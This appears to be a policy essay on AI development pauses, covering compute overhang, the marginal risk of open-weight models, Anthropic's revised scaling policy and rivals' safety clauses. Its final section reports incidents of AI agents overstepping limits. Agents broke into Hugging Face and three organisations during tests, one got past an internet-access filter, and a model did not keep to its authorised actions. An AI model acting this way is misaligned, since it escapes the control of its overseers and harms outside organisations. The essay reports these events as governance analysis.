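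Critics replied that governments would abandon the pause rather than accept such a state. If so, tyranny is less likely, but the pause would eventually fail. A more useful reply is that governments could also restrict chip development and AI research to keep training from becoming so cheap. That would be easier than watching every computer, but far broader than the pause the signatories requested.

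Whether the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was worthwhile depends on the chance that six months would have turned into decades. Suppose, using invented figures, that a brief pause does one unit of good and an indefinite one does nine units of harm. The proposal is then worthwhile only if the chance of an indefinite pause is below 10%.

A temporary halt can become permanent or end quickly. Germany's nuclear closures began as a three-month moratorium, whereas the scientists who halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 replaced the halt with guidelines the following year. The letter's wording would have made an early end harder because it set a minimum length for the pause but no maximum. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe in six months, or even in decades.

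### Stopping now or at a danger threshold

Another participant in the debate compared the letter's pause with other policies that governments might adopt. Among the realistic options, they ranked a conditional pause first and full-speed development last. They placed iterative deployment, in which companies release models gradually, watch for harm and withdraw a model if necessary, between the two. They could not decide whether an unconditional pause at GPT-4's level was better or worse than iterative deployment. They thought a permanent worldwide ban might be best of all if countries could coordinate well enough, but set it aside as unrealistic.

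For example, they suggested halting when a model could complete 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80% reliability on each. Waiting should give safety researchers stronger models to study and produce clearer evidence of danger, which would make the public willing to support a longer pause. A rule against building demonstrably dangerous systems would also attract wider support than an immediate halt.

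The strongest argument against waiting for a model to fail a test is that governments need years to write laws and negotiate treaties. If they start only after the failure, the pause may come too late. Legislators can avoid part of this problem by passing the law and hiring the inspectors before any model reaches the threshold. But the tests might still miss a dangerous ability, or a company might learn to game them. An unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to evade. The choice depends mainly on how reliably tests can give warning and how much safety work requires stronger models.

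The same participant said their view would not change if they became more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment, because what matters is whether pausing is better than what would otherwise happen. That is the right comparison, but the level of risk still affects it. If the danger is tiny, even a pause that halves it may not justify delaying the benefits.

### Progress stored up during a pause

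The objection that a pause would create a compute overhang applies even if everyone complies. Companies would stop training stronger models, but manufacturers would keep improving chips, and researchers would keep finding algorithms that achieve the same result with less computation. Companies may also stockpile chips. When the pause ended, they could use the better algorithms and all the new chips at once, and the next model may be far stronger than the last.

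Belrose calculated that if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause. On the same trend, it would buy only about 15% more after six months. Better algorithms may add to that gain. Barnett cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. If language models improved equally fast, the two trends together would make each dollar about 1.8 times as effective after six months. That could produce a noticeable jump, but the problem would be much smaller than the one Belrose described for a long pause.

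Whether the jump cancels the delay depends on how much of the missed progress developers recover at once. Suppose capability rises by one point a month and becomes dangerous at 24 points above today's level. Without a pause, developers reach that level in month 24. The table shows the effect of a six-month pause, after which growth returns to one point a month.

| Missed progress recovered at once | Jump after the pause | Dangerous level reached | Net delay |
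|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Half | 3 points | Month 27 | 3 months |
| All | 6 points | Month 24 | None |

Suppose also that each month of net delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, because researchers have longer to prepare, and each point of sudden jump raises it by 0.1 percentage points. If developers recover half the missed progress, the pause lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points. If they recover two thirds, the two effects cancel out. If they recover all of it, the pause raises the risk by 0.6 percentage points. But if the laboratories use the pause to agree on protocols they would not otherwise have written, the pause could be worthwhile even with no net delay.

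The result changes if the dangerous level is close, say four points away. At full speed, developers reach it in month four. With a pause and complete recovery, they reach it in month six, so the pause delays it by two months. But they then jump from today's models to two points above the dangerous level, without building the intermediate models that might have shown warning signs.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external paused progress, which then surged as better inputs became available. The closest case was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and rose quickly in the 1960s, once car builders could use jet engines, but did not quite return to its earlier trend. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition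 than before it, which gives no sign that production costs suddenly dropped when the ban ended.

This is reasonable evidence against treating complete recovery as the normal result. It is weaker evidence that an AI pause would produce no jump, since few of those technologies depended so heavily on an input improving as fast as computer chips. AI Impacts also gives reasons why the input itself might improve more slowly. AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a pause would reduce the incentive to develop better ones, and investors and skilled workers might leave the field. In the example above, if growth ran at half speed for the first year after the six-month pause and there was no jump, developers would reach the dangerous level in month 36, a year later than without the pause.

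These effects depend on people expecting the pause to last. A six-month halt with a firm end date would give investors little reason to leave and chip-makers little reason to cut back, so developers could later make up a larger share of the missed progress, though they would have missed less. A long or open-ended halt would build up more potential progress but also do more to discourage the work that produces it.

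### The eleven months after GPT-4

The companies did not stop, yet GPT-4 remained the top model for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to a capability index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many test results. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. A six-month pause starting with the letter would have ended in September 2023, about five months before Claude 3 Opus took the lead.

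The pause could have delayed the models that later overtook GPT-4, even though no company released a stronger model during those six months. While GPT-4 led, companies continued to train models, buy chips and do research, and some of that work led to the later models. The index measures released models, not the training that the letter proposed to pause, so it would have looked the same until September with or without a pause.

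The length of the delay would have depended on when each company trained its models. The pause would have pushed back a run that produced a stronger model if the run fell entirely within the six months, but it might not have affected a run that began in October. Long runs are more likely to overlap with a pause. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, a much later model. A six-month halt could delay an entire run of that length.

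GPT-4's long lead gives the Future of Life Institute some support on catch-up time, since no rival released a stronger model within six months even at full speed. But the letter would have let rivals train models up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused, so the gap could have narrowed without anyone violating the pause. An index of released models also doesn't measure how far ahead OpenAI's unreleased work was, or how close its rivals' was.

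Events also support part of Belrose's no-action forecast. The Decoder reports that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took first place, and that a leader typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. This looks more like a series of modest advances than one sudden leap. It does not confirm her claim that a pause would have caused a leap, because nobody paused.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the index's growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The acceleration happened without a pause, but if laboratories had paused in 2023, critics would probably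 have cited it as proof of overhang, and a simple comparison of progress before and after the pause would have seemed to support them.

Laboratories did not stop voluntarily, and governments did not impose the moratorium. Users would not have missed out on a more capable model, because none was released during the proposed six months. The record does not show whether laboratories would have honoured a joint commitment or used the time to write good protocols. The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 does not show that the pause was unnecessary, because the signatories also hoped to reduce risks from later models.

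## Withholding a model when similar ones are available

A developer that has trained a powerful model can still choose who may use it. It can keep the model inside the company, offer it through an online service that it monitors, or publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone can download the model, run it in private and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. Withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not have done without it, so the case for withholding depends on the model's marginal risk.

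### What a new model adds, and to what

Analysts measure marginal risk against three baselines: no AI, the internet and other existing tools, and already released models. Search engines now show answers written by AI, so analysts who want an internet baseline without AI have to filter it out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker's chance of success is 3% without AI, 4% with today's internet and existing tools, 6% with the best model already released, and 7% with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points compared with no AI, three compared with existing tools, and one compared with the best released model. The one-point figure is the right one for a company deciding whether to release the new model, provided that the best released model stays available whatever the company does. The four-point figure measures how much AI as a whole has helped attackers.

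How people can access a model matters as well as how capable it is. If the only comparable model runs on a service whose owner can monitor and ban users, publishing the weights of an equally capable model still adds risk, because nobody can monitor or ban the people who download it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open models, defining marginal risk as the danger of deliberate misuse that they add to the danger from closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method. The analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk without open models, works out the defences that already exist, presents evidence of the risk an open model adds, judges how hard it would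 be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases. For example, a study might show that a model explains how to grow a pathogen but not check whether a textbook does too. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too thin to determine the marginal risk, which does not mean the risk is low.

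In July 2024, NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict the ones then available (NTIA, 2024). The agency considered the specific risks of open weights rather than the general risks of AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Published weights cannot be recalled, yet NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities existed.

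The recommended practice has changed little since then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also advises developers to compare an open model with existing tools and proprietary models before release, and reports that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. It reserves the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. It warns that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm the model will lead to, because users may later remove the safeguards or train the model further.

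### Novices in a laboratory

In an experiment on marginal risk, the control group is the baseline. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use the internet, but all known AI chatbots and AI search summaries were blocked. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

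The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed it, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

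A statistical model fitted after the trial pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it, although the estimated probability of some improvement was about 86%. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The practical effect of a 1.4-fold gain depends on the starting chance of success, since it raises a 5% chance to 7% but a 50% chance to 70%.

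The control group had the internet but no AI, so the trial measured what the chatbots of 2025 added to ordinary internet research. If the control group had also had the best downloadable model of the time, the trial would have measured what the closed models added to the internet and that model together. This is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to withhold a closed model, and the difference between the groups would probably have been smaller. If the control group had been limited to printed textbooks, the trial would have measured the combined value of the internet and AI. That difference might have been large, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

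The result doesn't cover the models of 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158.2. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month, scores 151.6. By then anyone could download a model roughly as capable, on that general index, as the best one in the trial, so the baseline for the next release included tools like those the AI group had used.

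The index is not a test of biology, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. They note that newer biology-specific models make fewer errors and that novices may become better at getting help from AI. On the other hand, the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

### What counts as available under California law

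California legislators wrote different baselines into two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a "covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A covered model was, broadly, one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, or an expensive modification of such a model. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative".

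Smaller AI models therefore counted as available sources. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, roughly 6% of the threshold. If a model of that size answered a dangerous question, the developer of a much larger one could have argued that its model caused no critical harm by giving the same answer. As training methods improved, models below the threshold would have become more capable, so the exception would have covered more answers.

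SB 53 has a narrower exception. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act, excludes from catastrophic risk any risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, with no minimum size. No general-purpose AI model therefore counts as an available source, whether it is a rival's chatbot or a small open model. The baseline is the internet and existing tools, which may include AI systems too specialised to meet the definition. It is unclear from the wording whether a chatbot's answer counts once someone posts it on an ordinary website.

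Developers face lighter consequences under SB 53, though, because the act makes large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Both exceptions also cover only information, so neither bill would excuse a model that carried out a cyberattack on its own just because another model could have done the same.

### Ten small steps

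A company can measure marginal risk accurately and still contribute to a large increase in total risk. Suppose developers release ten models in turn, each adding half a percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and a rule permits any release that adds less than one point to the risk from models already available. The rule would permit all ten releases, which together add five points.

| Release | Added to the previous release | Added since before the first release |
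|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Every release passes, and together they add five points. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the world before the first release, the second release would have failed.

The moving baseline is still correct for some decisions. If nine models are public and nobody can recall them, withholding the tenth prevents half a point of risk, not the full five. But a regulator who approves all ten, or a company that releases all ten, is responsible for the whole series. When two companies have equally dangerous models ready, each can truthfully say that withholding its own achieves nothing if the other releases, although they could prevent the increase if both withheld. Some companies' safety policies use similar reasoning to allow weaker safeguards if rivals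 have weakened theirs.

A fixed baseline can mislead too, because defences improve. If each release adds 0.5 points of risk and defenders then remove 0.3, the total after ten releases is two points. A regulator would do better to estimate the total risk at each release and cap both the total and the amount each release adds.

Experiments can easily miss small differences between one model and the next. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 5.5% at the 5% significance level. Ten trials the size of Hong's, each comparing a new model with the last, could easily all find no significant difference even as the success rate doubled from 5% to 10%. A single trial comparing the tenth model with the original baseline would need only about 430 people in each group. Evaluators therefore have a practical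 reason to keep using an old baseline after newer models come out.

### How long withholding delays access

The set of available models changes over time. If an open model of similar strength will appear in four months, a company that withholds its own weights delays unmonitored access by about four months. This also limits the downside of withholding, because researchers and small firms that want to run a model privately wait only those four months.

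In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model released so far and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher increased the estimated lag to six months.

Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

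A company worried about one kind of misuse needs to know how far open models lag behind closed ones in the relevant ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes much longer planning, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model from February.

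The gap may not be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. The lag could be longer still on the hardest work. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two government institutes jointly tested another leading open model and found it far behind the best American models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

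An exceptional model would also take longer to match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If the trend continued and open models stayed four to seven months behind it, they would match such a model after roughly 11 to 14 months. They would catch up sooner if the trend sped up.

The observed lags come from a period when closed companies were selling access to most of their best models. Developers of open models could train on those models' answers, a method known as distillation. If a company let nobody outside use its model, open developers might take longer to match it. But a rival closed company might sell something comparable much sooner, since the lead on Epoch AI's index changes hands so often. That rival could at least monitor how its customers used the model.

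An open model that only matches a closed one in capability may still add risk. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

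### What defenders can do in that time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software, and get the fixes installed, before attackers have an equally strong model without safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences.

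Suppose, again with invented figures, an open model with a new hacking ability adds 0.2 percentage points of risk a month until defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit, which takes them six months. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the added risk is 1.2 points. If it withholds them but gives defenders access, and an equivalent open model appears after four months, attackers have only two months to exploit the flaws, and the added risk is 0.4 points. But if the developer gives nobody access, defenders start work only when the open model appears, so the added risk is still 1.2 points but begins four months later. In this example, withholding the model reduces the total risk only if defenders can use it in the meantime.

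Fixing the flaws doesn't protect users until they install the updates. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so an open model can be dangerous before it matches frontier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Software makers can shorten users' exposure by delivering updates sooner after they publish the fixes.

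AISI cautions that its results apply only to hacking. In biology, defenders may need to develop vaccines or change how suppliers screen DNA orders, and a delay of four to seven months may be too short for either.

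## One company stopping while its rivals continue

A company that stops training falls behind in developing all its later models, while one that only withholds a finished model can keep training the next. The usual argument against one company stopping alone is that less careful companies would take its place. Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

### The replacement argument

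In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong protections. It said the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

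The baseline here is a no-action forecast in which rivals keep going. This is realistic, since no company can order its competitors to stop, but it isn't enough to support the argument against stopping. If rivals carried on as before, the company's departure would remove its own share of the danger and add none. The argument also requires that rivals do more, or become more dangerous, because the company has stopped.

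Rivals might do more than they otherwise would because customers, researchers and investors move to them. How many move depends on what the company gives up. A company that stops training but continues to sell its existing models keeps most of its customers at first, then loses them as other models improve. It can also keep its chips and use them for safety research, so rivals can't rent them.

Rivals might become more dangerous if they had relied on the company's safety research or felt pressure to match its standards. Carlsmith replies that a company can stop and still do safety research for everyone to use. It could even spend more of its resources on that research, though it would be working behind the frontier. Open models trailed closed ones by only some months in 2026, so its researchers could study fairly recent models, but they would have no say in how anyone trained the newest ones.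 Stopping may also make rivals more careful, because a developer with one fewer competitor may feel able to test for longer. Carlsmith lists a small reduction in the pressure to race among the reasons a company might have for stopping.

When one company stops, who takes up its research matters as much as how much of it they take up. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation, a contributor to the group Anima Labs who uses the name antra argues that outsiders could already do a lot of capability research with modest computing power, but mostly don't because the market expects the leading laboratories to succeed first. Antra fears that regulating those laboratories would scatter the research among developers nobody tracks. The conversation offers no measurements to support this. By the same reasoning, less research would scatter if only one laboratory stopped,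 because the market would still expect the remaining leaders to succeed first, and outsiders would have little more reason to try than before.

### Three companies

In this invented example, three companies each create a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, about 3% in total, and one of them stops.

| What happens to the work of the company that stops | Risk from the displaced work | Total monthly risk |
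|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it over | 0% | 2% |
| Half moves to equally dangerous companies | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Half moves to companies twice as dangerous | 1% | 3% |

In the last case there is no gain. More generally, if a share *d* of the work moves to rivals and is *k* times as dangerous there, the total risk is 2 + *dk* percent, and stopping helps as long as *dk* is less than 1. A company that thinks its replacements would be four times as dangerous should stop only if it expects less than a quarter of its work to move. If they would be as dangerous as the company, stopping helps unless all the work moves.

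Side effects can determine whether stopping helps or hurts. If the company that stopped did safety research that cut everyone else's risk by a tenth, the total in the last row would fall from 3% to 2.7%. If its departure instead made the other two companies' existing work a tenth more dangerous, the total would rise to 3.2%.

Suppose all three companies correctly believe that the last row describes their situation. Each sees that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so all three continue and the risk stays at 3%. Each treats the other two companies' decisions as fixed, although those companies are continuing for the same reason.

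If all three companies stopped, the effect on risk would depend on who was ready to take over their work. Suppose a group of less careful outsiders had only enough chips and staff to replace half of one company's work. The risk would then fall to 1%. If the outsiders could replace half of the work of all three, the risk would stay at 3%, and a joint halt would not lower it unless it covered the outsiders too.

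In the middle row, stopping lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the company that stops bears the whole loss of business while everyone shares the benefit. It may continue for that reason and still cite displacement as its justification. Each company also has a motive to think its rivals are more dangerous than itself, and if all three think so, at least two are wrong about at least one rival. If each would prefer to stop provided the others did, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt, the companies mainly need assurance that the others will stop.

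### Spending a lead or leaving the race

The three companies in the example are equally far along. A company that is ahead can burn its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase. With a four-month lead, it can spend three months on testing and still finish first. Few customers would leave in the meantime, because no rival would have anything better to sell. The replacement argument therefore has little force against this kind of restraint.

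The drawback is that the company gains only as much time as the length of its lead. A leader typically stays on top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, which is long enough for a round of tests but probably not for developing a new alignment method. Carlsmith also points out that everyone may be racing to gain a lead they can then use up by pausing. A company that rushes for a year to gain a two-month pause may have made its rivals rush as well.

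Carlsmith gives several reasons why a company might drop out of the race instead, and not all of them depend on displacement. If the company wants to lower the total risk, it has to estimate *d* and *k*. It may instead want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, whether or not they do. Or it may believe that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else will. A forecast that rivals will continue doesn't affect either of the last two reasons, so a board that accepts one of them can agree with every number in the table and still stop.

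### Anthropic's pledge before version 3.0

When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, it acknowledged that the policy "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safety work fell behind. It thought this would give its staff a strong incentive to solve the safety problems so that training could resume. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as committing Anthropic to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

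Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, had more detailed rules. If a model needed stricter security than Anthropic could provide, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability until it had met the standard. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

Version 2.2 combined several baselines. To decide whether a model gave dangerous help with biological and similar weapons, Anthropic compared what people with basic scientific training could do using the model with what they could do using online resources available in 2023. It fixed the year to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating, and no rival's release could change that comparison. When it tested its defences against misuse, though, Anthropic asked whether attackers could get much more help from its systems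 than from "other available tools", which improve every year.

A footnote to the same version already gave the old pledge an exception based on marginal risk. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

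### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed what it would do regardless of other companies separately from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In effect, the industry list describes an ideal alternative, while the company list is Anthropic's estimate of what it can manage alone.

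Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. One situation is that Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it commits Anthropic to using up its lead but not to dropping out of the race.

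In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them. In Version 3.0, Anthropic did not promise to delay in the case people worry about most, where a careless competitor is level with it or ahead.

Anthropic partly addressed this gap in April by adding a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps that statement. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications. The company could consider pausing and then decide against it, so outsiders can't tell from the statement what it would do.

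If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a risk report explaining how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to approve the report, but when the comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it. Anthropic has promised to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total risk is small.

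These checks are useful because they force the company to write down its forecast. Their weakness is that Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the three-company example, each company's risk looks unavoidable to the other two, although the three could avoid all of it by agreeing to stop. A reviewer of one of these reports should therefore ask whether rivals would continue regardless of what Anthropic did, or are continuing partly because Anthropic is.

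### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

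The last reason is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly the case where it could not provide the necessary protections. The difficulty of providing them shows that a pause might have been long, but that is a reason to drop the pledge only if a long pause would do no good, which again depends on displacement. An Anthropic executive made the point more directly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

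In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

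The footnote in version 2.2 supports Karnofsky's reading of the wording, but the critics still have a point about the pledge's purpose. Rivals, employees and governments learn something from a promise to pause only if the company would keep it when doing so put it at a disadvantage, and the most predictable disadvantage is that rivals catch up. If everyone had read the pledge as conditional on what competitors did, it would have reassured them less from the start.

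Anthropic's account also contains evidence against treating rivals' behaviour as fixed. According to the account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later built similar filters against bioweapons. If a company's example can raise standards elsewhere, withdrawing it may lower them, and an estimate of displacement should include that effect. Mowshowitz raises the same worry when he asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This evidence is limited, though, because the policies and filters were relatively small burdens for rivals, and nobody knows whether they would copy a pause.

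### Clauses about rivals at other companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had built or released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The baseline is the world after the rival has acted, which is a more demanding test than a forecast that some rival eventually will.

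In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind argued that some protections do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said its own use of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This gave the company more discretion than OpenAI's clause did, since it could delay measures just because others had not yet adopted them.

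Even OpenAI's conditions might not prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose three companies each have safeguards rated eight out of ten. If one drops to five, the other two can drop to six and still be more protective than the first. If it later drops to three, they can drop to four. Each of their reductions can look harmless when the baseline assumes that the least careful company has already weakened its safeguards, so that company ends up determining how far the others may go.

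*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Most of the policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's policy scored highest, but the study predates version 3.0 of that policy.

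The researchers recommend that companies state in advance the maximum risk they will accept, so that outsiders can see if it changes. This would provide a fixed baseline alongside the moving one, though it would not settle whether a company should stop when its rivals continue. Companies have some reason to avoid such precision. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so promising less reduces the risk of a fine.

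### The company pauses of 2026

Several months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company had paused training on the models involved, according to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*.

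Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

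Anthropic's pause was narrower, and came after its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted hacking evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all other use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only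 when it was confident that further safeguards were in place.

A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI withheld the new model, but customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

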